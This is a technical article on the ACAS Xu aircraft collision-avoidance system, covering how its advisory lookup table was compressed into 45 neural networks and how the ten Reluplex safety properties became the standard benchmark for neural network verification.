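# ACAS Xu Neural Collision Avoidance as a Test Case for Neural Network Verification

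## Aircraft collision avoidance by lookup table, and what it means to verify a neural network

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks other traffic from on board and, when a collision threatens, issues an advisory, an instruction to turn, climb or descend. The turn advisories come from a very large table of scores that engineers compute in advance. In 2016 researchers found that a neural network could reproduce an early version of that table in about a thousandth of the space. A year later a group at Stanford University published a program for proving facts about neural networks and tried it on 45 small networks that stood in for the table. Those networks have been the standard test case for neural network verification ever since.

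### From TCAS II to ACAS X

A collision avoidance system is the last layer of protection against midair collisions, after airspace design and air traffic control. It acts mainly in the final minute before a possible impact. The aircraft that carries the system is the *ownship*, and the aircraft it must avoid is the *intruder*.

Airliners have carried TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, since the 1990s. TCAS II projects both aircraft forward in a straight line. If the projected paths come too close too soon, it uses a long set of hand-written rules to select a climb or a descent, assuming the pilot will respond after five seconds. Pilots do not always respond that way. Over Überlingen in 2002, one pilot followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS advisory to climb. The logic did not reverse the other aircraft's advisory, and the two collided. *Next-Generation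 Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) treats the accident as a symptom of the deterministic model beneath the rules. The rules are also hard to retune. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small change can shift the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that engineers struggle to predict, and denser traffic has meanwhile produced more and more nuisance alerts.

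The US Federal Aviation Administration has funded a new approach, ACAS X, since 2009. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists its variants: ACAS Xa for airliners, with an optional extension, Xo, for operations such as closely spaced parallel approaches; Xu for unmanned aircraft and sXu for small ones; Xr for helicopters; and Xp, a possible future version for light aircraft. ACAS Xa issues only climbs and descents, as TCAS II does. Many drones climb too slowly to rely on these alone, so ACAS Xu also issues turns, and the 45 networks deal only with those turns.

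### How engineers fill the table

ACAS X selects advisories from a table of numbers instead of a set of rules. To produce the table, engineers first model the encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. It consists of the states the two aircraft can be in, the actions open to the ownship (here, the advisories), the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward or penalty for each step. The probabilities allow for an intruder that accelerates at random and a pilot who responds late. Reaching a collision state carries a very large penalty. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one, because pilots would soon stop trusting a system that alerted at every passing aircraft.

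Dynamic programming then works out a score for every advisory in every state. The calculation runs backwards in time. At the moment of a possible collision the scores are obvious: one cell of the grid is a collision and the others are not. One step earlier, the program takes each cell and each advisory, finds the cells to which the advisory would probably lead, and averages their values by likelihood. The best of these averages becomes the value of the cell, and the program moves back another step. In symbols, the score of advisory *a* in state *s* is

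Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

where R is the reward, P is the probability of arriving in state s′, the sum runs over all next states, and the maximum runs over the advisories a′ available there. This takes every possible trajectory into account without listing any of them. For an early version of the vertical logic, Kochenderfer and colleagues needed about ten minutes on a desktop computer.

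The resulting policy can differ from what people would expect a safe system to do at close range. In a simplified vertical example, the best action in the last few seconds before a collision is to issue no advisory, because no climb or descent could still prevent the impact and an alert would only add a small penalty.

In flight, the system consults the table once a second. Because sensor readings can be wrong, ACAS X looks up a weighted set of likely states, averages each advisory's scores across them and issues the advisory with the best average. Papers differ on whether the best score is the highest or the lowest. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues describe the horizontal table as favoring the highest score, whereas the 45 networks favor the lowest.

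### An encounter in seven numbers

Seven variables describe a horizontal encounter. The ranges below are from the networks' training, as reported in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022). The last column gives an example of two aircraft at the same altitude flying straight at each other.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft | 12,000 ft |
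| θ | angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | −180° to 180° | 0° |
| ψ | heading of the intruder relative to that of the ownship | −180° to 180° | 180° |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 600 ft/s |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 600 ft/s |
| τ | time until loss of vertical separation | 0 to 100 s | 0 s |
| a_prev | previous advisory | one of five | clear of conflict |

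The distance, angles and speeds describe the encounter in the horizontal plane. A single number, τ, represents all vertical motion, which keeps the table small enough to compute. The state must also include the previous advisory because the penalties for reversing or strengthening it depend on what it was. Even in this compact form, the table that Julian and colleagues worked with has 120 million states, each with five scores.

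Each of the five scores corresponds to one advisory. *Clear of conflict* (COC) means that no turn is necessary. *Weak left* and *weak right* are turns at 1.5° per second, and *strong left* and *strong right* are turns at 3° per second. The advisories are meant to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Analysts of the networks count an NMAC when ρ is below 500 ft and τ is zero. An NMAC is a cautious proxy for a collision, because Katz and colleagues, in their 2025 review, put the chance that an NMAC is an actual collision below one in ten.

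In the example, the aircraft close at 1,200 ft/s and will meet in ten seconds. If the ownship begins a strong turn at once and the intruder holds its course, the ownship, flying at 600 ft/s, follows an arc with a radius of about 11,500 ft. After ten seconds it has turned through 30° and moved about 1,500 ft sideways, so the intruder passes well clear. A weak turn would move it about 780 ft, which is still enough. If the system issues COC for five seconds before a strong turn, the ownship has moved only about 390 ft sideways when the aircraft pass, and the encounter ends in an NMAC.

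### What a verifier does

The neural networks used here do simple arithmetic in layers. Each node in a hidden layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each of the 45 networks takes in the distance, the two angles and the two speeds, and returns five scores. The other two state variables, τ and the previous advisory, determine which network runs. There is one network for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories.

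A ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero, so a network of ReLUs is linear wherever none of them switches between the two. This makes exact reasoning possible but laborious, because each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks has 300 ReLUs and therefore up to 2^300 combinations of ReLU settings.

Verifying such a network means determining whether it satisfies a *property*, which consists of a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The property holds if every input in the region produces an output that meets the condition. For ACAS Xu, the region might contain all encounters with an intruder straight ahead and approaching, and the condition might be that COC does not get the best score. The verifier either finds an input in the region that breaks the condition, called a *counterexample*, or proves that none exists.

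A network with one input and two ReLUs shows how verification differs from testing. Let y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x), and consider the claim that y never exceeds 1 for x between 0 and 2. Tests at 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 all return 1, which suggests that the claim is true. A verifier would split the problem into cases according to which ReLUs are active. For x between 0 and 1, both ReLUs pass their inputs on, so y = x + (1 − x) = 1. For x above 1, the second ReLU returns zero and y = x, so the claim is false, and x = 1.5 is a counterexample. If the claim covered only x between 0 and 1, the first case would prove it for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

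A verifier is *sound* if it never reports that a false property holds, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Some fast methods are sound but not complete. For example, in the small network, with x between 0 and 1, each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1, so y cannot exceed 2. This bound is correct and quick to find, but it doesn't settle whether y can exceed 1.

In *Reluplex*, which introduced the 45 networks to the field, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) show that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a complete verifier's running time may grow exponentially in the worst case. Their program uses floating-point arithmetic, and although it checks for accumulated rounding errors and corrects them, they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. The same small reservation often applies to other properties reported as "proved"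 in this literature.

### Simulation, open-loop claims and closed-loop claims

Aviation engineers usually judge a collision avoidance system by simulation and flight tests. Julian and colleagues ran the compressed versions of the table through 1.5 million simulated encounters with varied geometries and sensor noise. Unlike a proof about a network, simulation can yield a *risk ratio*, which is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it, in a statistical model of real traffic. But if NMACs occur once in a billion encounters, estimating their probability directly takes billions of runs. Any finite number of runs also leaves a continuum of the network's possible inputs untested. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to cover those inputs.

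Such a proof covers less than it may sound, because the properties in *Reluplex* are *open-loop*, meaning that each concerns a single evaluation of one network. The outcome of the head-on encounter above depended on a series of advisories, one every second, and on the path the ownship flew between them. A network could pass a test of its advisory at 12,000 ft and still cause an NMAC with its advisories over the next five seconds. The claim that no permitted starting position leads to an NMAC is *closed-loop*, because the network's output moves the aircraft and the new position becomes the network's next input. Bak and Tran call closed-loop verification over the full operating range "a sort of grand challenge".

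A closed-loop claim also requires a model of everything outside the network. Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors, an ownship that obeys every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions all make collisions easier to avoid, so a collision found under them is hard to blame on unrealistically difficult conditions. A proof of safety that rests on them would not cover an intruder that turns.

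### Systems with similar names

The literature uses the name "ACAS Xu" for several different things, and results for one do not automatically apply to another. The 45 networks derive from an early prototype of the horizontal logic and issue no climbs or descents. A counterexample in one of them shows a fault in that network, but the table it approximates may not have the same fault.

HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS are simplified open-source systems with their own tables and networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes them as proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa. HorizontalCAS is easy to confuse with the 45 networks because it has the same five turn advisories. However, it fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 ft/s, which removes two variables and makes the verification problem much smaller.

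The American standards body RTCA (2020) published the finished ACAS Xu specification in December 2020 as DO-386, a document of 1,935 pages. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, released the jointly developed text four days later as ED-275. *ED-275 Vol. I* (2020) contains the performance standards, and *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020) contains the algorithms. The standardised system issues vertical as well as horizontal advisories, sometimes both at once, and coordinates them with other equipped aircraft. It also requires less of the ownship than the idealised models do, allowing up to five seconds before an initial turn begins.

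The standardised logic uses lookup tables, not neural networks. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five horizontal tables, one for each previous advisory, with nearly 90 million states each. The total is almost 450 million, compared with the 120 million reported in 2016, so the two groups evidently used different versions.

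ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, has a separate RTCA standard, DO-396, from December 2022. According to EUROCONTROL, neither ACAS Xu nor ACAS sXu was approved for operations in European airspace as of April 2025. The European Union (2025) requires large aeroplanes to carry TCAS II or ACAS Xa but exempts unmanned aircraft.

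## Compressing the advisory table into 45 neural networks

### Why the table had to shrink

Dynamic programming for the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu produces hundreds of gigabytes of scores. The developers cut this by a factor of about 180 by dropping grid points where the scores change smoothly. The 120 million states that remained in 2016 have 600 million scores, which take up 2.4 GB at four bytes each.

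The tables in the finished standard are larger still. Boniol and colleagues describe a grid with 10 values of τ, 12 of each aircraft's speed, 41 of the distance and 39 of each angle, which gives nearly 90 million states per table. Each of the five tables takes up 944 MB, or roughly two bytes per score, and the full set needs about 4.7 GB.

Aircraft computers have much less room. Christensen and colleagues cite a current GE Aerospace flight management computer with 512 MB of memory. Modern hardware could hold a few gigabytes, but certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so the developers wanted a version that would run on older equipment. There is no formal limit, but *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) suggests that anything under 120 MB would do.

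Ordinary file compression wouldn't reduce the memory needed, because the computer would have to unpack the whole table before using it. An early version of ACAS Xa saved space by exploiting the many states in which several advisories have identical scores. This method was enough for its vertical tables, but the horizontal tables of ACAS Xu were too big for it.

### Merging parts of the table

In 2016, Julian and colleagues tried two ways of shrinking the table. In one, which they called origami compression, they looked for parts of the table that nearly repeat each other.

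The method first splits the table into 25 sub-tables, one for each pair of previous advisory and next advisory. For each combination of distance, angles and speeds in a sub-table, it finds the lowest score across all values of τ, stores that minimum separately, and subtracts it from the scores for that combination. Many of the sub-tables look alike afterward. Some are also close to mirror images, because a left turn away from an intruder on the right is much like a right turn away from an intruder on the left. The method therefore compares each sub-table with the others both unchanged and with the signs of θ and ψ reversed.

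To decide whether two sub-tables are similar enough to merge, the program takes the absolute difference between them at every point and computes

d = (standard deviation of the differences) / (average range of the two sub-tables)

It merges them if d is below a chosen tolerance, ε. The table below shows the results for increasing values of ε, with the neural network from the same paper for comparison. The NMAC rates come from simulation.

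| Representation | Distinct sub-tables | Size | States where the best advisory changes | NMACs per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 25 | over 2 GB | none | 1.546 |
| Origami, ε = 0.0003 | 15 | 812.6 MB | 0.34% | 1.545 |
| Origami, ε = 0.002 | 8 | 492.6 MB | 0.36% | 1.545 |
| Origami, ε = 0.003 | 7 | 446.9 MB | 5.98% | 1.296 |
| Origami, ε = 0.03 | 1 | 172.7 MB | 11.61% | 1.554 |
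| Neural network | – | 2.4 MB | 2.07% | 1.272 |

With eight sub-tables, origami reproduces the original table almost perfectly but needs nearly 500 MB. Even a single shared sub-table exceeds the 120 MB target, and its quality is worse. The single-sub-table version alerts in much the same places at τ = 60 seconds as at τ = 0, even though at τ = 60 the aircraft have a minute before they lose vertical separation. The version with ε = 0.003 has fewer NMACs than the original table mainly because it alerts more often, in 65% of encounters instead of 55%.

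### Training a network on the scores

The other approach replaces the stored scores with a function that computes them. Linear regression had a typical error of 17.9, about the same as the standard deviation of the scores, so it was hardly better than always guessing the average. Decision trees of up to 100 MB had a typical error above 3 and picked the wrong advisory in more than 6% of states. The neural network had a typical error of 0.92 and picked the wrong advisory in about 2% of states.

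This first network took all seven state variables as inputs and was trained to approximate the table's five scores for each state. Training started from random parameters. Each step ran the network on a batch of 65,536 states, measured how far its scores were from the table's, and adjusted every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The program went through the whole table 1,200 times, which took four days on a machine with four graphics processors.

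Machine learning researchers normally hold back some data to test whether a network performs well on cases outside its training data. Here the goal was to memorise a finite table, so the developers trained and tested on all of it.

The choice of loss function, which measures the network's error, mattered a great deal. The usual one, squared error, treats a score that is too high the same as one that is too low. But in many states the best two advisories have nearly equal scores, and a small error in the wrong direction swaps them. Training the network to predict only the best advisory would avoid this, but ACAS Xu needs the scores themselves to average them over likely states and to combine them across multiple intruders.

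Julian and colleagues therefore used an *asymmetric* loss, which punishes errors more heavily if they could change the advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give a later version of the formula. Let e be the network's score minus the table's score for one advisory, with higher scores being better. The loss for that advisory is

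- e², if the best advisory scores too high or another advisory scores too low;
- c(e² + |e|), if another advisory scores too high;
- c(N − 1)(e² + |e|), if the best advisory scores too low.

N is the number of advisories, here five, and c is 40. The factor N − 1 compensates for each state having four other advisories but only one best one. The 2019 version added the term |e|. Without it, the penalty for a very small error would almost vanish, even if the error were large enough to swap two advisories. In the 45 released networks, the best advisory has the lowest score, so "too high" and "too low" are reversed.

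Suppose the table scores weak left at −5.0 and COC at −5.2, and the other three advisories much worse. Two networks each get those two scores wrong by 0.2 and the other three exactly right.

| | Weak left | COC | Advisory issued | Squared error | Asymmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | −5.0 | −5.2 | weak left | – | – |
| Network A | −5.2 | −5.0 | COC | 0.08 | 48 |
| Network B | −4.8 | −5.4 | weak left | 0.08 | 0.08 |

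The two networks have the same squared error, although A advises the aircraft to continue when it should turn. Under the asymmetric loss, A's error on weak left contributes 40 × 4 × (0.04 + 0.2) = 38.4 and its error on COC contributes 40 × (0.04 + 0.2) = 9.6. The total, 48, is 600 times B's loss.

When trained with ordinary squared error, the network matched the table's advisory in only 72–74% of the states where that advisory was a turn. Training with the asymmetric loss raised this to 90–94%.

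The asymmetric loss does little to preserve the order of the remaining advisories. The 2016 network changed the order of the top two in 24% of states and the order somewhere among all five in 38%. This is harmless when the system uses a single state, but it could matter when the system averages over several states or combines results for several intruders, because an advisory that ranks second in every state can have the best average.

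### From one network to 45

The single network was small but slow. Running it took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, about 50 times as long as looking up the table. ACAS Xu acts once a second, and each time it could need hundreds of runs, because it may have to track 30 intruders, consider several likely states for each and look ahead to work out how long an advisory should last. Its computer would also be much slower than a modern one.

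Julian and colleagues first tried pruning, which removes the connections with the smallest weights and retrains the rest. Image-recognition networks can lose 90% of their connections this way without harm, but removing 60% from the ACAS Xu network doubled its error rate and would still have saved far too little time.

The developers got better results by training a separate small network for each of the 45 combinations of τ and previous advisory. Only one network runs for any given state, so each lookup takes about a fiftieth of the arithmetic. The system took 3% less time than the original table. Training took about two hours per network and a day for the full set.

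The drawback of the split is that a network trained for τ = 0 cannot learn from the data for other values of τ. Boniol and colleagues also question splitting the table by τ. When they encoded the standardised tables exactly, they found that τ influenced the advisory less than the other variables did.

The released networks each have five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 nodes and five outputs. A layer needs one weight for every connection from the previous layer and one constant for every node, so the number of parameters is

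- 5 × 50 + 50 = 300 for the first hidden layer;
- 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) = 12,750 for the other five hidden layers;
- 50 × 5 + 5 = 255 for the output layer.

Each network has 13,305 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, one network takes up about 53 KB and all 45 take up 2.4 MB. Together they are almost exactly the size of the single network they replaced, which had about 600,000 parameters.

The networks in the 2018 paper are slightly smaller, with 45 nodes per hidden layer and about 11,000 parameters. They are therefore a different set from the 45 networks that Katz and colleagues released with Reluplex, and results for one set may not hold exactly for the other.

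### How the networks did in simulation

The simulation of 1.5 million encounters, published in 2016, tested only the single large network. The encounters came from a statistical model of the airspace and were weighted by how likely they were. The network did better than the table it was trained on. NMACs fell from 1.546 to 1.272 per 10,000 encounters, alerts from 55.5% to 53.1% of encounters, and reversals of direction from 0.74% to 0.69%.

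A network can outperform the table it approximates. The table stores scores only at grid points, and between them the system uses the scores of the nearest point. The network computes a score for the exact state, which smooths out the jumps between grid points. In one simulated encounter from the 2018 paper, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and so avoided an NMAC.

The evidence for the improvement is limited. If all the encounters had equal weight, the two rates would correspond to about 232 and 191 NMACs, which are small counts to compare. The encounters were also mostly near misses. Julian and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that alerting early often produces unnecessary alerts, and a broader sample of traffic might not show the same reduction.

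The first set of 45 small networks did noticeably worse. By then the developers had revised the table because the original too often issued COC mid-encounter and then had to alert again. They compared the networks with the revised table in 10 million encounters.

| Version | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.70% |
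| First set of 45 networks | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.75% |
| After removing a penalty from the training data | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.35% |
| After also allowing for in-flight adjustments | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.14% |

The first set had 25% more NMACs than the table, even though a map of its advisories looked like a good match. Two features of the table caused much of the gap.

When the aircraft is already turning, the table sharply lowers the score of COC if flying straight would bring the aircraft within 4,000 ft of the intruder. This penalty keeps the turn from ending too soon, but it starts abruptly at the 4,000 ft boundary. The networks compute continuous functions, so they would have to use much of their capacity to approximate the jump, which would make their scores less accurate elsewhere. The developers therefore removed the penalty from the training data and had the system add it back afterwards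 with a short calculation.

The other was a set of adjustments that ACAS Xu makes to the scores in flight. For example, after a strong turn it lowers the scores of COC and weak turns, again to keep the system from weakening its advisory too early. The asymmetric loss had raised the best advisory's score and lowered the others, so these adjustments were often too small to change which advisory scored highest. The developers solved this by applying the adjustments before deciding which advisory the loss should treat as best.

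The final networks had slightly fewer NMACs than the table, about 21 fewer per 10 million encounters if each encounter counts equally. The networks still reversed direction more often.

### Agreement with the standardised tables

In April 2026, Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 released networks, one for each previous advisory, with the tables of the finished standard. They ran each network on the states in its table and counted how often the advisories matched, with separate counts for states where the table's advisory is COC and states where it is a turn.

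| Network | Agreement where the table says COC | Agreement where the table orders a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

An overall average would hide most of this difference, because COC fills a large part of the table. If it filled 90%, the first network's average agreement would be 93.7%. A program that always answered COC, and so never avoided a collision, would score 90%.

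The separate figures also count all disagreements alike. If the table's advisory is a strong left, a weak left counts as much of an error as COC or a strong right. In the head-on example from the previous section, a weak turn in place of a strong one still prevented the NMAC, whereas five seconds of COC did not. Many disagreements may also lie at the edge of an alerting region, where the network starts or ends a turn a moment earlier or later than the table. The simulations suggest that some of these differences are harmless or even helpful. Finding out how many disagreements are dangerous would require following the aircraft through whole encounters.

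Boniol and colleagues take the low figures as evidence that networks are weakest where a correct advisory matters most. They attribute this to turn advisories occupying narrow regions of the table with complicated boundaries, which are hard to approximate. This explanation is plausible and fits the 2016 results, in which turn advisories were also harder to reproduce than the table as a whole.

But the 2017 networks were not trained on these 2020 tables. The training table had nine values of τ and about 2.7 million states for each pair of τ and previous advisory. The standardised tables have ten values of τ and nearly 9 million states for each pair. The developers may also have changed the scores in those years, as they had between the 2016 and 2018 papers.

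The 57–70% figure therefore reflects both what the networks lost in compression and how much the ACAS Xu logic changed after they were trained. It is a good reason not to replace the current tables with the 2017 networks, though nobody proposes that. It probably understates how well neural networks can compress a table. The single large network reproduced 90–94% of the turns in its own table. More recently, Christensen and colleagues trained networks for the simpler HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS systems and tested them on the same tables, and the best designs reproduced at least 97% of the entries. That figure is again an average over all states, so it could hide lower accuracy on turns.

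Comparing the 45 networks with the table they were trained on would separate the two effects, but outside researchers do not have that table. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) instead samples random encounters and uses the original networks' scores as the correct answers. This shows whether a modified network still behaves like the original, but not where the original differed from the table.

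## The ten safety properties and how they became a benchmark

Outside researchers can check the 45 networks against ten published properties, although they cannot compare the networks with the original lookup table. Katz and colleagues wrote the properties for *Reluplex* and gave the exact bounds of each in an appendix.

### The properties and their bounds

In the table below, distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians (0.1 radian is about 5.7°). Angles are measured anticlockwise, so a positive θ means the intruder is to the left of the ownship's nose. If a row omits an input, that input may take any value in its range. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

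| No. | Situation | Input region | Required output | Networks checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant intruder, much slower than the ownship | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | COC score is at most 1,500 | All 45 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Same as property 1 | COC does not have the highest score | 36: every network whose previous advisory is a turn |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | COC does not have the lowest score | 42: all except previous advisory COC with τ = 60, 80 or 100 s |
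| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying the same way but slower | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | COC does not have the lowest score | Same 42 as property 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400; 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400 | Strong right has the lowest score | Previous advisory COC, τ = 0 s |
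| 6 | Intruder far away | 12,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 62,000; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π or −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.7; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005 | COC has the lowest score | Previous advisory COC, τ = 0 s |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | All inputs | Neither strong turn has the lowest score | Previous advisory COC, τ = 100 s |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left | −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; v_own ≥ 600; v_int ≥ 600 | COC or weak left has the lowest score | Previous advisory weak left, τ = 100 s |
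| 9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right | 2,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 7,000; −0.4 ≤ θ ≤ −0.14; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 150; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 150 | Strong left has the lowest score | Previous advisory weak right, τ = 5 s |
| 10 | Intruder far away after a strong left | 36,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; 900 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | COC has the lowest score | Previous advisory strong left, τ = 20 s |

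This comes to 171 pairs of a property and a network.

The short descriptions are often broader than the bounds. The appendix describes property 6 as "If the intruder is sufficiently far away, the network advises COC", but its bounds cover only intruders at least 40° off the ownship's nose and on a heading within 0.3° of directly opposite the ownship's. *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a tutorial from MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, paraphrases the property as COC whenever the aircraft are more than 12,000 ft apart. That rule would be dangerous because two aircraft approaching head-on at top speed close a 12,000 ft gap in five seconds. The tutorial also gives the intruder's speed in property 4 as 0 to 400 ft/s, while the appendix gives 700 to 800 ft/s.

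### Where the properties came from

Two of the five people who wrote *Reluplex*, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had also developed the networks. They knew that a map of the advisories should show a few solid regions around the ownship, each with a single advisory. But a map drawn from sampled inputs could miss a patch of wrong advisories. Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the networks do not order unnecessary turns, that alerting regions contain no inconsistent advisories, and that strong turns do not appear when τ is high.

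The properties express the designers' expectations about where each advisory should apply. Four (5, 6, 9 and 10) require one particular advisory everywhere in a region, and property 8 allows either of two. Properties 3 and 4 forbid COC, and property 7 forbids both strong turns. Property 2 is weaker because it only stops COC from being the worst of the five options. Property 1 limits the size of a score.

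Some of the bounds look oddly precise, but they are round numbers in the units the networks use internally, where 55,947.691 ft is exactly 0.6, 1,145 ft/s is 0.45 and 60 ft/s is −0.45. Whoever set the bounds of property 1 evidently chose them on that scale and then converted them to feet and feet per second.

### Property 3 as a question for a solver

The networks take rescaled inputs instead of raw values in feet and radians. During training, the developers subtracted a mean from each of the five inputs and divided by a range, so that all five would have similar sizes. A solver that works on the rescaled network must be given the property in the same units. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* lists the constants, which give the following region for property 3.

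| Input | Physical bounds | Subtract | Divide by | Normalised bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
| θ | −0.06 to 0.06 rad | 0 | 2π | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| ψ | 3.10 to π rad | 0 | 2π | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
| v_own | 980 to 1,200 ft/s | 650 | 1,100 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| v_int | 960 to 1,200 ft/s | 600 | 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

For example, the lower bound on distance becomes (1,500 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = −0.3035. The upper bounds on ψ and both speeds come from the limits of the networks' input range.

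The region includes an intruder whose heading is 3.12 radians from the ownship's but leaves out one at −3.12, although the two encounters are mirror images.

The other half of the query concerns the outputs. Call the five scores y₀ to y₄, for COC, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Property 3 holds if, for every input in the region, at least one other score is lower than y₀. Solvers search for inputs, so they receive the opposite condition:

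y₀ ≤ y₁ and y₀ ≤ y₂ and y₀ ≤ y₃ and y₀ ≤ y₄

A counterexample is an input in the region that meets all four inequalities. Because the inequalities are not strict, a tie for the lowest score also counts as a violation. The scores need no conversion here because the same rescaling applies to all five and preserves their order.

Properties that require a particular advisory are more awkward to negate. Property 5 fails if any of the other four scores is as low as the one for strong right, so its negation joins four inequalities with "or". A solver that accepts only "and" needs four separate queries. Property 6 needs eight, because its region also has two parts, one on each side of the ownship. *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for the CAISAR platform, which passes verification problems to several solvers, describes how CAISAR makes these splits automatically and combines the answers.

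### Property 1 limits a score

Property 1 concerns an ownship near its top speed and an almost stationary intruder more than nine nautical miles away. Even flying straight at each other, the two aircraft would need at least 44 seconds to meet. A very bad score for COC would make no sense there, so the property caps the score at 1,500.

Property 1's ceiling doesn't determine which advisory the network issues. If COC scores 1,400 and every turn scores 10, property 1 holds, but the network advises a turn and COC is the worst option, which violates property 2. If COC scores 1,600 and every turn scores 2,000, the network correctly advises COC but violates property 1.

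A limit on the score can still be useful, because ACAS Xu averages scores, and one wildly wrong score could distort an average even if the five scores were in the right order. But 1,500 is a generous limit. The networks' output scale has a mean of 7.52 and a range of 373.95, which apparently reflects the spread of scores in the training data, and the limit is about four times that range above the mean. Property 1 therefore rules out absurd scores for COC but does little to ensure that a plausible score is accurate.

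Property 1 is also the simplest of the ten to write for a solver, because its negated output condition is a single inequality, y₀ > 1,500. The output does need rescaling here, so CAISAR writes the limit as 3.9911, which is (1,500 − 7.52) / 373.95.

### How much the properties cover

The share of a network's input space that a property covers is the product of five fractions, each the width of the property's region in one input divided by that input's full range. For property 3 this is 0.49% × 1.9% × 0.66% × 20% × 20%, or about one part in 40 million.

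| Property | Share of one network's input space |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 40 million |
| 4 | zero (ψ has a single value) |
| 5 | 1 in 180 million |
| 6 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 7 | all of it |
| 8 | 1 in 920 |
| 9 | 1 in 32 million |
| 10 | 1 in 29,000 |

Property 7 covers far more of the input space than any other property, but it applies to only one network. The other nine properties together cover about 0.02% of the combined input space of the 45 networks, and nearly all of that comes from properties 1 and 2, where the intruder is far away.

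These shares weight all inputs equally, but an intruder at 1,500 ft matters more than one at 50,000 ft, so a small region close to the ownship may matter more than its volume suggests. Even so, proving all ten properties would establish almost nothing about what 44 of the networks do in most encounters.

None of the ten properties is defined in terms of collisions. All are open-loop, meaning they constrain individual advisories rather than the resulting flight paths, and a single advisory may have little bearing on whether a near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs. Property 5, for example, specifies how to turn when the aircraft are 250 to 400 ft apart with no vertical separation left, which already counts as an NMAC, the event the system is meant to prevent.

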